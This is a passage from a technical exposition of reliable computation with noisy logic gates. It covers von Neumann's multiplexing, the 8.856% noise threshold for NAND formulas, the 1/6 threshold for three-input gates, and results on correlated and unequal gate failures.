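But if the nervous system consists of such bundles, most of the 10¹³ units are redundant copies, and there are 28,000 times fewer operations to protect. N then falls to 23,000. Allowing a serious error every six months instead of every 10,000 years reduces it only to 19,000. Von Neumann concluded that N is around 20,000 for any demanding but realistic standard of reliability. He considered this impractical for the technology of his day but not unreasonable for the tiny components of the brain. Shannon agreed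 that a similar scheme could at least be the basis of the brain's reliability. He put the redundancy at 60,000 to 1 for an automaton as large and fast as the brain that makes about one error in a hundred years.

These estimates show that a brain has enough parts for multiplexing, but they are not evidence that it works this way. The failure rate of 0.5% is also assumed rather than measured in neurons. Von Neumann did see some similarities, since nerves are bundles of fibers and he thought certain pools of neurons might restore signal levels. Such a pool would have to restore at least two levels, because moving every signal to the same level would erase the information.

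His main doubt about multiplexing was that it follows a fixed plan from mathematical logic "too slavishly". The nervous system seemed to him more flexible. It mixes electrical pulses with chemical processes, and its pulses appear to convey quantities by their frequency rather than by a digital code. It also seemed to need far fewer sequential steps than a computer for problems of similar complexity. He went on to consider bundles in which the share of active wires represents a continuous quantity. He warned that even plausible explanations of the nervous system "should be taken with a very large grain of salt".

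### Finding a wiring that works

Von Neumann's statistical analysis assumes that the wrong wires lie at random positions before every layer. A real network has fixed connections, and he acknowledged that he had sidestepped the question of which fixed permutation would work, though he did suggest one. In his scheme, N is a power of two and each wire is labeled with a string of binary digits. Each wire moves to the place whose label has the last digit at the front, so wire 0011 goes to place 1001. He surmised, without proof, that at ε = 0.5% a bundle of about 500 · ln(s/δ) wires could then hold a bit for s steps with error probability δ. For a million steps and an error probability of one in a million, that is about 13,800 wires.

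Dobrushin and Ortyukov, who made the argument for logarithmic cost rigorous in 1977, used random wiring instead. Gács (1989), in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays*, describes their restoring unit as several layers of majority gates, in which each gate reads three randomly chosen wires from the layer before. Even if the gates fail 1% of the time, the unit turns a bundle with fewer than 30% of its wires wrong into one with fewer than 10% wrong. Three layers are enough on average, since the share of wrong wires falls from 30% to 22%, then 13%, then 6%. The designer makes the random choice only once. If a random wiring has any chance of working, at least one fixed wiring works, although this argument does not identify it.

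Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, gave an explicit construction that wires the gates as an expander graph, a sparse network in which the connections from any small set of points spread out widely. If a small number of wires are wrong, even fewer gates receive mostly wrong inputs. This holds wherever the wrong wires are, so their positions no longer have to be random.

### Faults that are not independent

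Von Neumann gave examples of what his simple failure model leaves out. A NAND gate might fail more often when both inputs are on than when only one is, and its failure probability might change over time or differ from its neighbor's. He did not attempt the calculation for such gates.

Later models relax the assumption of independence. In his 1986 lecture, Pippenger required only that each gate work with at least a given probability, whatever the inputs are and whichever other gates have failed. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács, 1986) requires that any k particular failures all occur with probability at most pᵏ. Neighboring failures may then be related, as long as large groups of them are no more likely than they would be with independent gates. Neither condition covers a common cause such as a drop in the supply voltage. If a drop makes a thousand gates fail together once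 in a million steps, the probability is 10⁻⁶, while Gács's condition with p = 1% allows only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Redundancy within the same circuit helps little against such an event, because the copies fail together.

### When the logarithm is unavoidable

Dobrushin and Ortyukov used parity as their example of a function that needs the logarithmic factor. Parity is 1 when an odd number of the n input bits are 1. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so the circuit has to receive every bit correctly.

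They first treated part of each gate's noise as noise on its input wires. If no gate reads more than k wires, every wire can flip independently with probability ε/k without making the gates any less reliable. If each input bit enters the circuit on m wires, all m wires for a given bit flip with probability (ε/k)ᵐ, and later gates cannot detect the error. On average this happens to n(ε/k)ᵐ of the n bits. To keep that number small as n grows, m has to grow in proportion to log n, so the circuit needs on the order of n log n wires and gates, whereas a faultless circuit for parity needs only on the order of n.

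The published proof of this had a gap, which Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) found and repaired in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks with Noisy Gates*. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had considered the probability that exactly one of the input bits is lost, and had inferred from a small value that each bit must enter on many wires. But that probability is also small when the circuit typically loses many bits at once. The new proof takes every odd number of lost bits into account, since any of them reverses the parity. It shows that if the answer may be wrong with probability p, the average number of wires per input bit is at least

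(ln(2n) − ln ln(1/(1 − 2p))) / ln(k/ε).

With two-input gates, ε = 0.5% and p = 10%, the bound is 2.7 wires for the parity of a million bits and 5.0 for a trillion. It therefore proves that the redundancy has to grow, but not that anything like von Neumann's 14,000 wires is necessary.

The repaired proof covers only parity, while the original claim was about all functions that are sensitive to their inputs. The sensitivity of a function is the largest number of bits in any one input that each change the output when flipped alone. The OR of n bits has sensitivity n, because when all the bits are 0, flipping any one changes the output. Gál (1991), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, proved that a function of sensitivity s needs on the order of s log s noisy gates. Gács and Gál (1994) published a proof under the same title. Evans and Pippenger,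 in *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees*, also credit Reischuk and Schmeltz with the full result, and note that the AND and OR of n bits therefore need n log n gates too.

This is compatible with Pippenger's finding that a constant-factor increase in gates is enough for almost all functions. Almost every function of n bits needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates even without noise, which is far more than the n log n gates that the lower bound requires. For n = 100, however, 2ⁿ/n is about 10²⁸, so nobody will ever build a circuit for a typical function of that size. Practical circuits compute the rare functions that need few gates. Some of these also need only a constant-factor increase, but parity, AND and OR need more.

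*Invariance of Complexity Measures for Networks with Unreliable Gates* (Pippenger, 1989) proved, for a new failure model, that switching to another complete set of gates changes the size and depth of a noisy network by at most a constant factor. The result holds when the noise is within the limits for both sets.

### Long wires and memory

All these constructions assume that longer wires are no noisier than short ones. Counting a wire's faults as faults of the gate that drives it works only if they stay below a fixed rate. Gács objected that the shuffled connections cannot fit into three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and that a long enough wire is likely to deliver a random bit. His alternative is an array of identical cells that communicate only with their neighbors. Such an array keeps its data in the same noisy cells for the whole computation, so it must correct the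 memory at every step, even in cells that are not computing anything.

A simple method works in three dimensions. The array stores each bit across a whole two-dimensional slice, and every cell repeatedly takes a majority vote of three nearby cells in its slice. In one or two dimensions, Gács had to organize the cells into colonies that simulate larger, more reliable cells, which form colonies in turn. The noisy cells also store the plan of this organization, so the array has to repair the plan too. No array of n cells can preserve even one bit for longer than a time exponential in n, because eventually enough cells will fail at once to erase it.

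## Formulas of noisy NAND gates

Von Neumann's limit of 1.07% applies to one particular construction, and other arrangements of NAND gates might tolerate more noise. Evans and Pippenger found the most that any formula of two-input NAND gates can tolerate. Their technical report appeared in September 1995 and the journal version in May 1998. The threshold is

ε₀ = (3 − √7)/4 ≈ 0.08856.

If every gate flips its output independently with the same probability ε, formulas of these gates can compute every Boolean function with bounded error when ε is below ε₀. When ε is above ε₀, they cannot compute any function that depends on more than one input.

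Earlier, an adaptation of von Neumann's argument for majority gates had shown that NAND formulas can tolerate a gate error rate of 1.187%, and an information-theoretic argument by Evans and Schulman had shown that they cannot tolerate 14.6%.

### Noisy inputs and two kinds of error

Evans and Pippenger set separate error bounds for 0s and 1s. A wire that should carry 0 may be on with probability at most δ₀, and a wire that should carry 1 may be off with probability at most δ₁. The two bounds must add up to less than 1, because otherwise a wire that is on with some fixed probability, regardless of the input, could satisfy both.

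NAND gates need separate bounds for 0s and 1s because input errors affect the two values differently. If both inputs should be 0, an error in just one of them leaves the output at 1, but if both should be 1, an error in either changes the output from 0 to 1. Outputs that should be 0 are therefore wrong more often than outputs that should be 1.

The definition also lets the inputs of a formula be as noisy as its output. Each time a variable appears at a leaf, it may be wrong with probability up to δ₀ or δ₁, independently of its other appearances, and the output's error probability must still stay within the same two bounds. The output of one formula can therefore serve as an input to another. To show that noisy gates can compute every Boolean function, it is enough to find one formula that computes NAND within these bounds, because copies of it can replace the gates of any formula.

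Most earlier work assumed perfect inputs. That makes the formula's task easier, so impossibility is harder to prove.

### The crude bound of 1.187%

The older argument uses a tree of three NAND gates to restore a signal. Two gates read four copies of the signal, a, b, c and d, and the third gate combines their outputs. Without noise, the tree computes (a AND b) OR (c AND d). The output is correct whenever at most one of the four copies is wrong.

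Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability at most ϑ. Four copies form six pairs, so the probability that two or more are wrong is at most 6ϑ². The probability that at least one of the three gates fails is at most 3ε. The tree therefore reduces an error of ϑ to at most

3ε + 6ϑ².

This is an improvement if ϑ lies between (1 − √(1 − 72ε))/12 and (1 + √(1 − 72ε))/12. At 1% noise, these limits are 3.9% and 12.7%. Repeated restoring brings any error in this range down to nearly 3.9%.

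A NAND gate that computes something new has an error of at most 2ϑ + ε, since either input may be wrong or the gate may fail. With inputs at 3.9%, this bound is 8.8%, which the trees can still restore. The argument works as long as a computing gate doesn't push the error past the upper limit, which is true up to ε = (3√22 − 14)/6, or 1.187%.

The crude argument overestimates the errors. At 1% noise, the true error levels are 3.1% for 0s and 1.1% for 1s, and a NAND of a 0 and a 1 is wrong 4.0% of the time instead of 8.8%. The estimate is too high partly because it counts every gate failure as an error, although a failing gate sometimes flips a wrong value back to the right one. It also assumes that 0s and 1s are equally vulnerable.

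### The exact calculation

To get the exact threshold, one has to follow probabilities instead of bounds on them. Let x and y be the probabilities that the two inputs of a NAND gate are on. In a formula these inputs are independent, so a perfect gate outputs 1 with probability 1 − xy. With noise, the probability of a 1 is

(1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)xy.

Evans and Pippenger simplify this by multiplying every probability by 1 − 2ε. With u = (1 − 2ε)x, v = (1 − 2ε)y and α = (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε), the scaled output is α − uv. The noise level now appears only in α, which is 1 for perfect gates and falls as ε rises.

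A restoring step passes independent copies of one signal through two layers of gates. The first layer turns u into α − u², and the second turns that into

α − (α − u²)².

The levels that a restoring step leaves unchanged are the solutions of u = α − (α − u²)². This equation has degree four, but it factors into

(u² + u − α)(u² − u + 1 − α) = 0.

One root of the first factor is negative and has no meaning as a probability. The other is

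u₀ = (√(1 + 4α) − 1)/2,

which even a single layer of gates leaves unchanged. The second factor gives two more levels,

u₋ = (1 − √(4α − 3))/2 and u₊ = (1 + √(4α − 3))/2.

The stable levels of a 0 and a 1 are u₋ and u₊. A single layer inverts the signal and so swaps them, and a second layer swaps them back. The level u₀ lies between them. Restoring steps move everything below u₀ towards u₋ and everything above it towards u₊.

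The two stable levels are real and distinct only if 4α − 3 is positive. As the noise rises, α falls and the levels approach each other, until at α = 3/4 they both meet the dividing point at ½. Setting (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε) equal to 3/4 gives 8ε² − 12ε + 1 = 0, whose smaller solution is ε = (3 − √7)/4.

In dynamical systems theory, a qualitative change like this in the long-run behavior of a repeated calculation is called a bifurcation. Gao, Qi and Fortes (2005), in *Bifurcations and fundamental error bounds for fault-tolerant computations*, used bifurcations to find exact thresholds for noisy NAND gates.

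The gates have to compute with a bit as well as hold it. When the two inputs agree, the output is correct, since two inputs at u₋ give an output at u₊ and two at u₊ give an output at u₋. When one input is a 0 and the other a 1, the output should be a 1, so it has to lie above the dividing point u₀. The product of u₋ and u₊ is 1 − α, so the scaled output is 2α − 1. Both 2α − 1 and u₀ equal ½ at α = 3/4. As α rises from there, 2α − 1 grows at least four times as fast as u₀, so the output lies above u₀ for every ε below ε₀, and gates that can hold a bit can also compute with it.

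### Gates that fail 5% of the time

At ε = 0.05, α is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the scaled levels are 0.176, 0.551 and 0.824. Dividing these by 0.9 converts them back to probabilities that a wire is on. The probability settles at 0.196 for a wire carrying 0 and at 0.916 for a wire carrying 1, and the dividing point between them is 0.612.

At the stable levels, a gate that reads two 1s gets at least one wrong input with probability 1 − 0.916², or about 16.2%. Its own noise raises the error to 19.6%, which is the error rate of a 0. A gate that reads two 0s gets two wrong inputs with probability 0.196², or about 3.8%, and its own noise raises this to 8.4%, the error rate of a 1. Each error rate produces the other in the next layer, so the levels persist.

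| Intended inputs | Intended output | Chance that the output is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.916 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.789 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.196 |

The NAND of unlike inputs is wrong 21% of the time, more than twice as often as an ordinary 1. But 0.789 is well above 0.612, so restoring steps can repair it:

| Restoring steps | Chance that the wire is on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.789 |
| 1 | 0.813 |
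| 2 | 0.837 |
| 3 | 0.858 |
| 5 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.913 |

The complete formula for one reliable NAND restores each of its two inputs L times, combines them in a single gate, and restores the output L times. At 5% noise, five restoring steps on each side of the gate are more than enough. Each step adds two layers, so the formula is then 21 gates deep.

The construction is also very large. Each restoring step needs four independent copies of its input, so ten successive steps need 4¹⁰, or about a million, copies of each variable. Replacing every gate of a balanced formula in this way makes the formula 21 times as deep. A formula ten gates deep, with about a thousand leaves, grows to about 10⁶³ leaves. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle but does not provide a practical design. Zlokapa and colleagues nevertheless use this construction as the outer layer of their scheme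 for noisy neurons.

### Gates that fail 10% of the time

At ε = 0.10, α is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is less than 3/4, so the two stable levels no longer exist. The only level left is the former dividing point, now at 0.606, and restoring steps move every signal towards it instead of away from it. The table shows what happens to a perfect 0 and a perfect 1 at both noise levels.

| Restoring steps | 0 at 5% noise | 1 at 5% noise | 0 at 10% noise | 1 at 10% noise |
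|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.948 | 0.252 | 0.892 |
| 5 | 0.191 | 0.918 | 0.421 | 0.771 |
| 10 | 0.195 | 0.916 | 0.491 | 0.714 |
| 20 | 0.196 | 0.916 | 0.551 | 0.660 |

At 5% noise, the difference between the probabilities that the output wire is on for a 1 and for a 0 settles at 0.72, however many restoring steps follow. At 10% noise, the difference falls to 0.11 after 20 restoring steps and below 0.02 after 50. The wire is then on about 61% of the time, almost regardless of the input.

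The same change occurs in random formulas, which are not designed to restore signals. *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (Mozeika, Saad and Raymond, 2010) uses methods from statistical physics to study layers of NAND gates in which each gate reads two randomly chosen outputs of the previous layer. If the first layer draws on three input bits and the gates are perfect, the network computes the majority of the three after about 16 layers. About 67% of the signals start out on when two of the bits are on, and about 33% when only one is. The dividing point for perfect gates, 61.8%, lies between these values. With noisy gates, the final level depends on the input only if ε is below 8.856%.

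Unlike the theorem, this calculation assumes perfect inputs. It gives the same threshold, but it covers only one family of random formulas, so it does not rule out that another arrangement of NAND gates could work at 10% noise.

### Why no other formula does better

The second half of the proof by Evans and Pippenger covers every formula of NAND gates. It starts, as Pippenger's earlier work did, from the fact that a tree with many inputs can't have all of them close to the root.

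In a tree of two-input gates, we can assign a weight of 1/2^d to each leaf that is d gates from the root. These weights add up to at most 1. If the formula depends on n variables, the leaves of at least one variable must therefore have a combined weight of 1/n or less, so each of these leaves is at least log₂ n gates from the root. In a formula with a million variables, for example, at least one variable appears only at leaves 20 or more gates from the root.

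The proof then fixes all the other variables so that the function's value still depends on this one. The formula now acts as a long channel for a single bit. If the formula computes the function reliably, flipping the bit must change the probability that the output is 1 by at least 1 − δ₀ − δ₁. This is impossible for large n, because the bit's influence shrinks as it passes through the noisy gates.

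Some gates increase the influence, which complicates the analysis. Unger gives an example with an OR gate, and the same numbers work for NAND. Suppose the gates fail 10% of the time, and changing the input bit raises the chance that each of a gate's two inputs is on from 75% to 85%. The chance that the gate's output is on then falls from 45% to 32.2%, so a difference of 10 points has grown to 12.8. If another NAND gate takes two such outputs as its inputs, its output differs by only 7.9 points. The first gate amplifies the difference because its inputs are on so often, but for the same reason its output is on less often, so the next gate reduces the difference.

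To account for this, Evans and Pippenger divide each influence by a weight that depends on the wire's level. The weight is 1 at the dividing point and falls linearly on either side, so a given difference counts for more on a wire that is nearly always on or nearly always off than on one near the dividing point. In the example, the weighted influence falls at both gates.

For any ε above ε₀, they prove that the weighted influence on a gate's output is at most λ times the larger of the weighted influences on its inputs, where

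λ = √(1 + 4α) − 1.

The factor λ is less than 1 exactly when α is less than 3/4. After k gates, the weighted influence is at most λᵏ times its initial value, and the true influence differs from it by at most a factor that does not depend on k. So when λ is less than 1, the bit makes no noticeable difference in a deep enough formula.

The two halves of the theorem meet because λ is also the steepness of the curve α − u² at the dividing point. Below ε₀, λ is greater than 1, so a single layer enlarges small differences around that point and restoring works. Above ε₀, no arrangement of gates can preserve influence.

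On its own, the limit on the number of inputs is weak. At 10% noise, λ is 0.970, so the influence falls by only 3% per gate, and the weights can mask an increase of up to about thirty times. If a difference of 10 percentage points in the output is enough, the argument excludes only functions of more than about 2¹⁸⁵ variables. But the definition lets formulas serve as inputs to one another. If noisy gates could compute any function of two variables within the error bounds, copies of that formula could be combined to compute functions of arbitrarily many variables within the same bounds. Any finite limit on the number of variables therefore implies a limit of one.

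When ε is exactly ε₀, λ is 1 and the proof fails. Evans and Pippenger conjectured that reliable computation is impossible there too. Unger later proved this in a theorem that also covers perfect inputs and every other type of two-input gate. Shutty, Wootters and Hayden give a general reason for such results in *Reliable Computation by Formulas of Noisy AND Gates and Noiseless XOR Gates* (2018). They show that reliable computation requires an amplifier, a finite network that increases a small bias in its inputs. An amplifier that works at some noise level also works at slightly higher noise, so there can't be a highest noise level at which reliable computation is still possible. Their proof applies to models in which the designer may choose among formulas at random.

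### The cost near the threshold

Close to ε₀, formulas still work, but they need more and more restoring steps. The last column of the table shows how many steps it takes to double a small distance from the dividing point.

| Gate noise | Level of a 0 | Dividing point | NAND of unlike inputs | Level of a 1 | Steps to double a small distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.066 | 0.616 | 0.918 | 0.976 | 2 |
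| 5% | 0.196 | 0.612 | 0.789 | 0.916 | 4 |
| 8% | 0.415 | 0.609 | 0.650 | 0.775 | 16 |
| 8.8% | 0.560 | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.654 | 233 |

Two things go wrong at once. Let Δ be the remaining margin, ε₀ − ε. The NAND of unlike inputs lies above the dividing point by an amount proportional to Δ, while the stable level of a 1 lies above it by an amount proportional to √Δ, which is much larger when Δ is small. At 8.8% noise, the output has to move about 17 times as far from the dividing point as it was at the start. Each restoring step also multiplies the distance by only about 1 plus a multiple of Δ. The number of steps is therefore of order

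(1/Δ) · log(1/Δ).

This is roughly the factor by which a reliable formula has to be deeper than one with perfect gates. Evans and Pippenger only sketch the derivation, and they leave open whether another construction could do better. Calculations by Mozeika and colleagues show a similar slowdown late in the process, when a signal is already close to its stable level. At 5% noise, each restoring step removes 42% of the remaining distance to that level. At 8% noise it removes 9%, and at 8.8% only 0.6%.

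The table also shows why a single error bound would not be enough. At 8.8% noise, a wire that should carry 0 is on 56% of the time, so it is usually wrong. The output still contains information, because a wire that should carry 1 is on 65% of the time. Reading the output requires running the formula repeatedly and comparing the share of 1s with the dividing point instead of with one half. About a thousand independent runs reduce the chance of a misreading to roughly one in a thousand.

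### When better gates do harm

The crude argument at 1.187% requires only an upper limit on the gates' failure rate, but the exact argument requires the rate itself because it relies on errors that cancel each other. Evans and Pippenger note that, as a result, their formulas "may suffer increased probability of error, for certain inputs" when the gates fail less often.

A circuit designed for noisy gates can give the wrong result if some of its gates are perfect, because the dividing point depends on the failure rate. If every gate fails 8.8% of the time, as the designer expects, a NAND of unlike inputs gives a wire that is on 61.0% of the time. This is just above the dividing point of 60.8%, so restoring steps slowly turn the wire into a clear 1. If the gates in the restoring steps are perfect instead, their dividing point is 61.8%, and they turn the same wire into a 0.

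If all the gates improve equally, the problem does not arise. At 5% noise, for example, the NAND of unlike inputs rises to 0.789, while the dividing point hardly moves. The problem comes from gates that differ in ways the designer doesn't know about. Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, proved that it affects formulas of two-input gates in general, not just one construction. The 8.856% threshold therefore applies to gates with a common failure rate, and does not guarantee reliable computation for every collection of gates that all fail less often than that.

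The theorem also does not cover faults that occur together. The calculation multiplies x by y because the two inputs of a gate are taken to be independent. In the extreme case, the two copies that a restoring gate reads are always right or wrong together, so both are on with probability x instead of x², and the output is on with probability (1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)x. This function is a straight line, so there is no dividing point for signals to move away from. Each layer multiplies the difference between a 0 and a 1 by 1 − 2ε, as in a chain of gates that only pass on a bit.

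### Circuits

Every formula is also a circuit, so circuits of NAND gates can compute any function when ε is below ε₀. It is not known whether they can also do so at higher noise. In a circuit, a gate's two inputs may both depend on the same earlier fault. The expression α − uv then no longer holds, and neither half of the calculation applies directly. Evans and Pippenger conjectured that the threshold is the same for circuits, and Unger made the same conjecture for all two-input gates. The best upper limit Unger cites for circuits of such gates is 14.6%, from Evans and Schulman.

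It is also unclear how much noise circuits can tolerate at a reasonable size. Tan and Chuang (2023), in *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design*, calculated how additional restoring steps change the noise limit for von Neumann's bundles of wires, which they treated as independent. The limit is 1.077% with one restoring step after each computing gate, which agrees with von Neumann's figure, and 2.515% with two. They report a widespread but unproven conjecture that the limit for such circuits approaches 8.856% as the number of steps grows.

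A second restoring step also reduces the number of wires needed. At 0.5% noise, making a malfunction ten times less likely takes about 640 extra wires per bundle with one restoring step, but only about 26 with two. Although the number of gates per wire rises from three to five, the total number of gates falls by more than nine tenths.

These wire counts also assume that the wires are independent. In a real bundle, neighboring outputs share some of their inputs and tend to be wrong together. Tan and Chuang estimated numerically that this correlation makes a bundle with one restoring step about as reliable as one with 47% as many independent wires, or 34% as many with two steps. A circuit so built needs two to three times as many wires as calculated for formulas, but its errors still fall exponentially as the bundle grows. This exponential fall depends on the wiring, because adding wires would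 not reduce the error if every output wire depended on the same few inputs.

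## Gates with more inputs, more signal values or unequal noise

The 8.856% threshold applies to gates with two inputs, and gates with three inputs tolerate almost twice as much noise. Hajek and Weller (1991) proved in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that the threshold for formulas of three-input gates is exactly 1/6. These formulas can compute every Boolean function with bounded error if every gate fails with the same probability ε below 1/6, but not if ε is 1/6 or more, even with perfect inputs.

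### How the gap closed for three inputs

Von Neumann had shown that majority votes can improve a signal for any ε below 1/6, but his construction computed reliably only up to 0.73%. More votes per step raise this limit. They bring the error down to the fixed point η₀, and a computing gate then raises it to at most ε + 3η₀. Further votes can reduce the error again as long as it is below one half, which holds for ε up to 9.471%.

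The sum ε + 3η₀ overestimates the probability of error, so an exact calculation gives a tighter result. Suppose the computing gate is a NAND of two signals that are each wrong with probability η₀. In the worst case, when both should be 1, at least one is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − η₀)², which is below one half only if η₀ is below 29.3%. This limit on η₀ corresponds to gate noise of 14.6%.

The remaining obstacle is that NAND outputs 1 for three of its four input combinations. When ε is close to 1/6, even the best signals are almost random, so a NAND gate outputs 1 most of the time whatever its inputs should be. Hajek and Weller got around this with a gate called XNAND, in a proof that they credit to an anonymous referee. It computes the NAND of x and y from one copy of x and two independent copies of y:

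| | y copies 0, 0 | y copies 0, 1 | y copies 1, 0 | y copies 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the copies of y agree, the output is the ordinary NAND. The other four entries in the truth table make the gate balanced, meaning it outputs 1 for exactly half of its input combinations. If each input is wrong with probability η, a noiseless XNAND gate is wrong with probability η when x and y should be equal and 2η(1 − η) when they should differ. Both probabilities are below one half whenever η is, and the gate's own noise cannot raise them above one half.

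For example, at 16% noise, repeated votes bring a signal's error to 37.9%. An XNAND gate raises it to at most 48.0%. Votes can still reduce that error, though at first each vote increases the signal's margin of accuracy over one half by only 2%. A plain NAND gate would be wrong 57.8% of the time when both inputs should be 1, and votes would then increase the error.

### Why three-input gates fail at 1/6

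The impossibility proof reduces the problem to remembering a single bit. As in the later proof for NAND gates, a formula with enough variables must have a variable that appears only far from the output. Hajek and Weller fix all the other variables and ask how well the output can still reflect this one.

Hajek and Weller describe each wire by two error probabilities, one for when the bit is 0 and one for when it is 1, and treat the pair as a point in a square. On the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the wire carries no information about the bit. For any error level a, the ends of this diagonal and the points (a, a) and (1 − a, 1 − a) are the corners of a parallelogram. They prove that if all the inputs of a gate lie in this parallelogram, its output lies in a narrower one, whose error level is that of a noisy majority vote.

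The proof first reduces the possible inputs to the corners of the parallelogram. Two of these corners are constants, which a gate does not need, and (1 − a, 1 − a) is a negated signal. That leaves three inputs with the same error probability a. The best gate's output then needs to depend only on how many of its inputs are 1, so the candidates are AND, OR, majority and their negations. A direct calculation shows that AND and OR do no better than majority when ε is at least 1/6.

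Layers of majority votes therefore preserve a bit at least as well as any other arrangement of three-input gates, but at this noise level they gradually lose it. At 20% noise, the error after ten layers is at least 42%. If a function depends on more than 3⁹ (19,683) variables, at least one must pass through ten gates, so every formula for the function is wrong at least 42% of the time on some input.

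### Five, seven and more inputs

Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended both halves of the argument to every odd fan-in k. With C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m items from n, the threshold is

βₖ = ½(1 − 2^(k−1) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2))).

The formula follows from how a majority vote changes nearly random signals. One input decides the vote only if the other k − 1 are evenly split, which has probability C(k−1, (k−1)/2) / 2^(k−1). Since any of the k inputs can decide the vote, a faultless vote multiplies a small margin over one half by k times this probability. As with three inputs, the gate's noise then multiplies the margin by 1 − 2ε. The threshold is the value of ε at which these two factors multiply to 1.

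| Inputs | Chance that the others tie | Growth of a small margin | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1.50 | 16.67% |
| 5 | 3/8 | 1.88 | 23.33% |
| 7 | 5/16 | 2.19 | 27.14% |
| 101 | 0.080 | 8.04 | 43.78% |

For large k, the threshold is about ½ − 0.63/√k, so halving its distance from ½ takes four times as many inputs. A gate needs 39 inputs to tolerate 40% noise.

These figures compare gates that all fail equally often, however many inputs they have. A designer cannot reach the higher thresholds by building large majority gates from noisy two-input gates, because the result is still a formula of two-input gates.

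### Two inputs, and other even numbers

The proof for odd fan-in relies on majority gates being balanced. With an even number of inputs, a gate that outputs 1 whenever at least a fixed number of its inputs are 1 cannot be balanced, because it must give the same output for every even split. Unger gives this as the intuitive reason why even fan-in is harder.

Unger's 2007 proof settled the case of two inputs. Evans and Pippenger had considered only NAND gates, which left open whether a mixture of gates could tolerate more noise. Unger showed that no mixture of the sixteen two-input gates works at an error rate of (3 − √7)/4, about 8.856%, or higher. He allowed perfect NOT gates, which leaves only two types of gate that depend on both inputs. One type consists of exclusive-or (XOR) and its negation, which never strengthen a signal. For example, the XOR of two bits that are each wrong 20% of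 the time is wrong 32% of the time. The other type consists of AND, OR, NAND, NOR and their variants with negated inputs.

Gates of the second type can temporarily increase an input's influence, so Unger, like Evans and Pippenger, weighted the influence by the level of the wire. NAND gates preserve influence best when their inputs are on about 61% of the time, and NOR gates when theirs are on about 39%. Unger's weight is symmetric around 50%, so it works for both and does not change when a NOT gate swaps the two levels. At 8.856% noise, no gate can increase the weighted influence, so alternating between types does not help.

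For gates with an even number of inputs, four or more, the exact threshold is unknown. Mozeika and Saad (2012), in *On reliable computation by noisy random Boolean formulas*, found a noise limit for random formulas built from balanced gates, where each gate combines k randomly chosen formulas from the previous step. Above this limit, repeating the step eventually produces every Boolean function equally often, whatever the initial formulas. For odd k, the limit equals Evans and Schulman's threshold. For even k, it equals the limit for k − 1, so it is 1/6 for both three and four inputs.

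Unbalanced gates can do better. With two inputs, balanced gates cannot restore a signal at all, but NAND gates can. With four inputs, gates that output 0 when at least three inputs are 1 can restore a signal even when the noise is above 1/6. At 18% noise, a layer of these gates leaves a level of about 56% unchanged and multiplies small differences around it by 1.06.

### Gates with unequal failure rates

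As with NAND formulas, the constructions for larger gates require all gates to have the same known failure rate. Hajek and Weller call such gates "reliably unreliable". This requirement matters because making some gates more reliable can make the output of an XNAND gate less reliable. Suppose that x should be 0 and y should be 1, and that all three inputs are wrong 45% of the time. A perfect XNAND gate is then wrong 49.5% of the time, and votes can reduce this error. If better gates upstream reduce the error in the two copies of y to 25%, the XNAND gate is wrong 52.5% of the time, and votes increase the error. For three-input gates that fail with probability at most ε, Hajek and Weller could conclude only that the threshold lies between 8.415% and 1/6.

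For two-input gates, Unger proved in 2010 that unequal failure rates do lower the threshold. In his model, an adversary chooses whether each gate is perfect or fails with probability α. The gates still fail independently, and the adversary cannot react to individual failures. For some α below 8.856%, the adversary can prevent every formula from reliably computing any function that depends on enough variables. If all the gates failed with probability α, suitable formulas could reliably compute all of these functions.

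The proof divides a formula into blocks 34 gates deep and follows the influence of one input bit through them. In each block, the adversary makes either all the gates noisy or all of them perfect. At 8.856% noise, every kind of block loses a fixed share of the weighted influence except a tree of NAND gates whose signals are all on about 60.8% of the time, or the equivalent tree of NOR gates. These signals are at the dividing point for noisy gates, where a restoring step would normally separate them.

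For perfect gates, however, the dividing point is 61.8%, and all the signals are below it. If the adversary makes the gates in this block perfect, the gates push every signal towards 0 and almost eliminate the difference between the signals. One of the two settings therefore always reduces the influence by at least a fixed factor. Since the loss changes continuously with the noise, this remains true at a noise level slightly below 8.856%.

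Unger's proof does not show how far below 8.856% the adversary can succeed. Below 1.187%, the older argument for NAND formulas rules it out.

A manufacturer who could test gates individually and use only those with similar failure rates would avoid the problem, since Evans and Pippenger's construction tolerates small differences. But Unger points out that manufacturers print the gates of a modern chip in place and cannot easily remove the ones that differ.

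### Signals with more than two values

Tan and colleagues studied gates whose signals take q values instead of two. In their noise model, a gate fails with probability ε and then outputs each of the q − 1 wrong values with equal probability. Restoring gates output the most common value among their inputs and break ties by choosing the tied value that comes first. With two values, two wrong copies out of three always outvote the correct one. Extra values can make the vote more reliable because wrong copies often differ from one another.

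With three inputs, however, this advantage isn't enough to raise the threshold. When signals are nearly random, a vote over three copies multiplies the correct value's small lead by (q + 1)/q, which falls as q grows because the copies agree less often. Noise multiplies the lead by 1 − qε/(q − 1), so votes strengthen even the weakest signals only if

ε < (q − 1)/(q(q + 1)).

The table gives the noise levels up to which votes can restore any signal in which the correct value is the most likely one.

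| Signal values | Three inputs | Five inputs | Limit for many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 50% |
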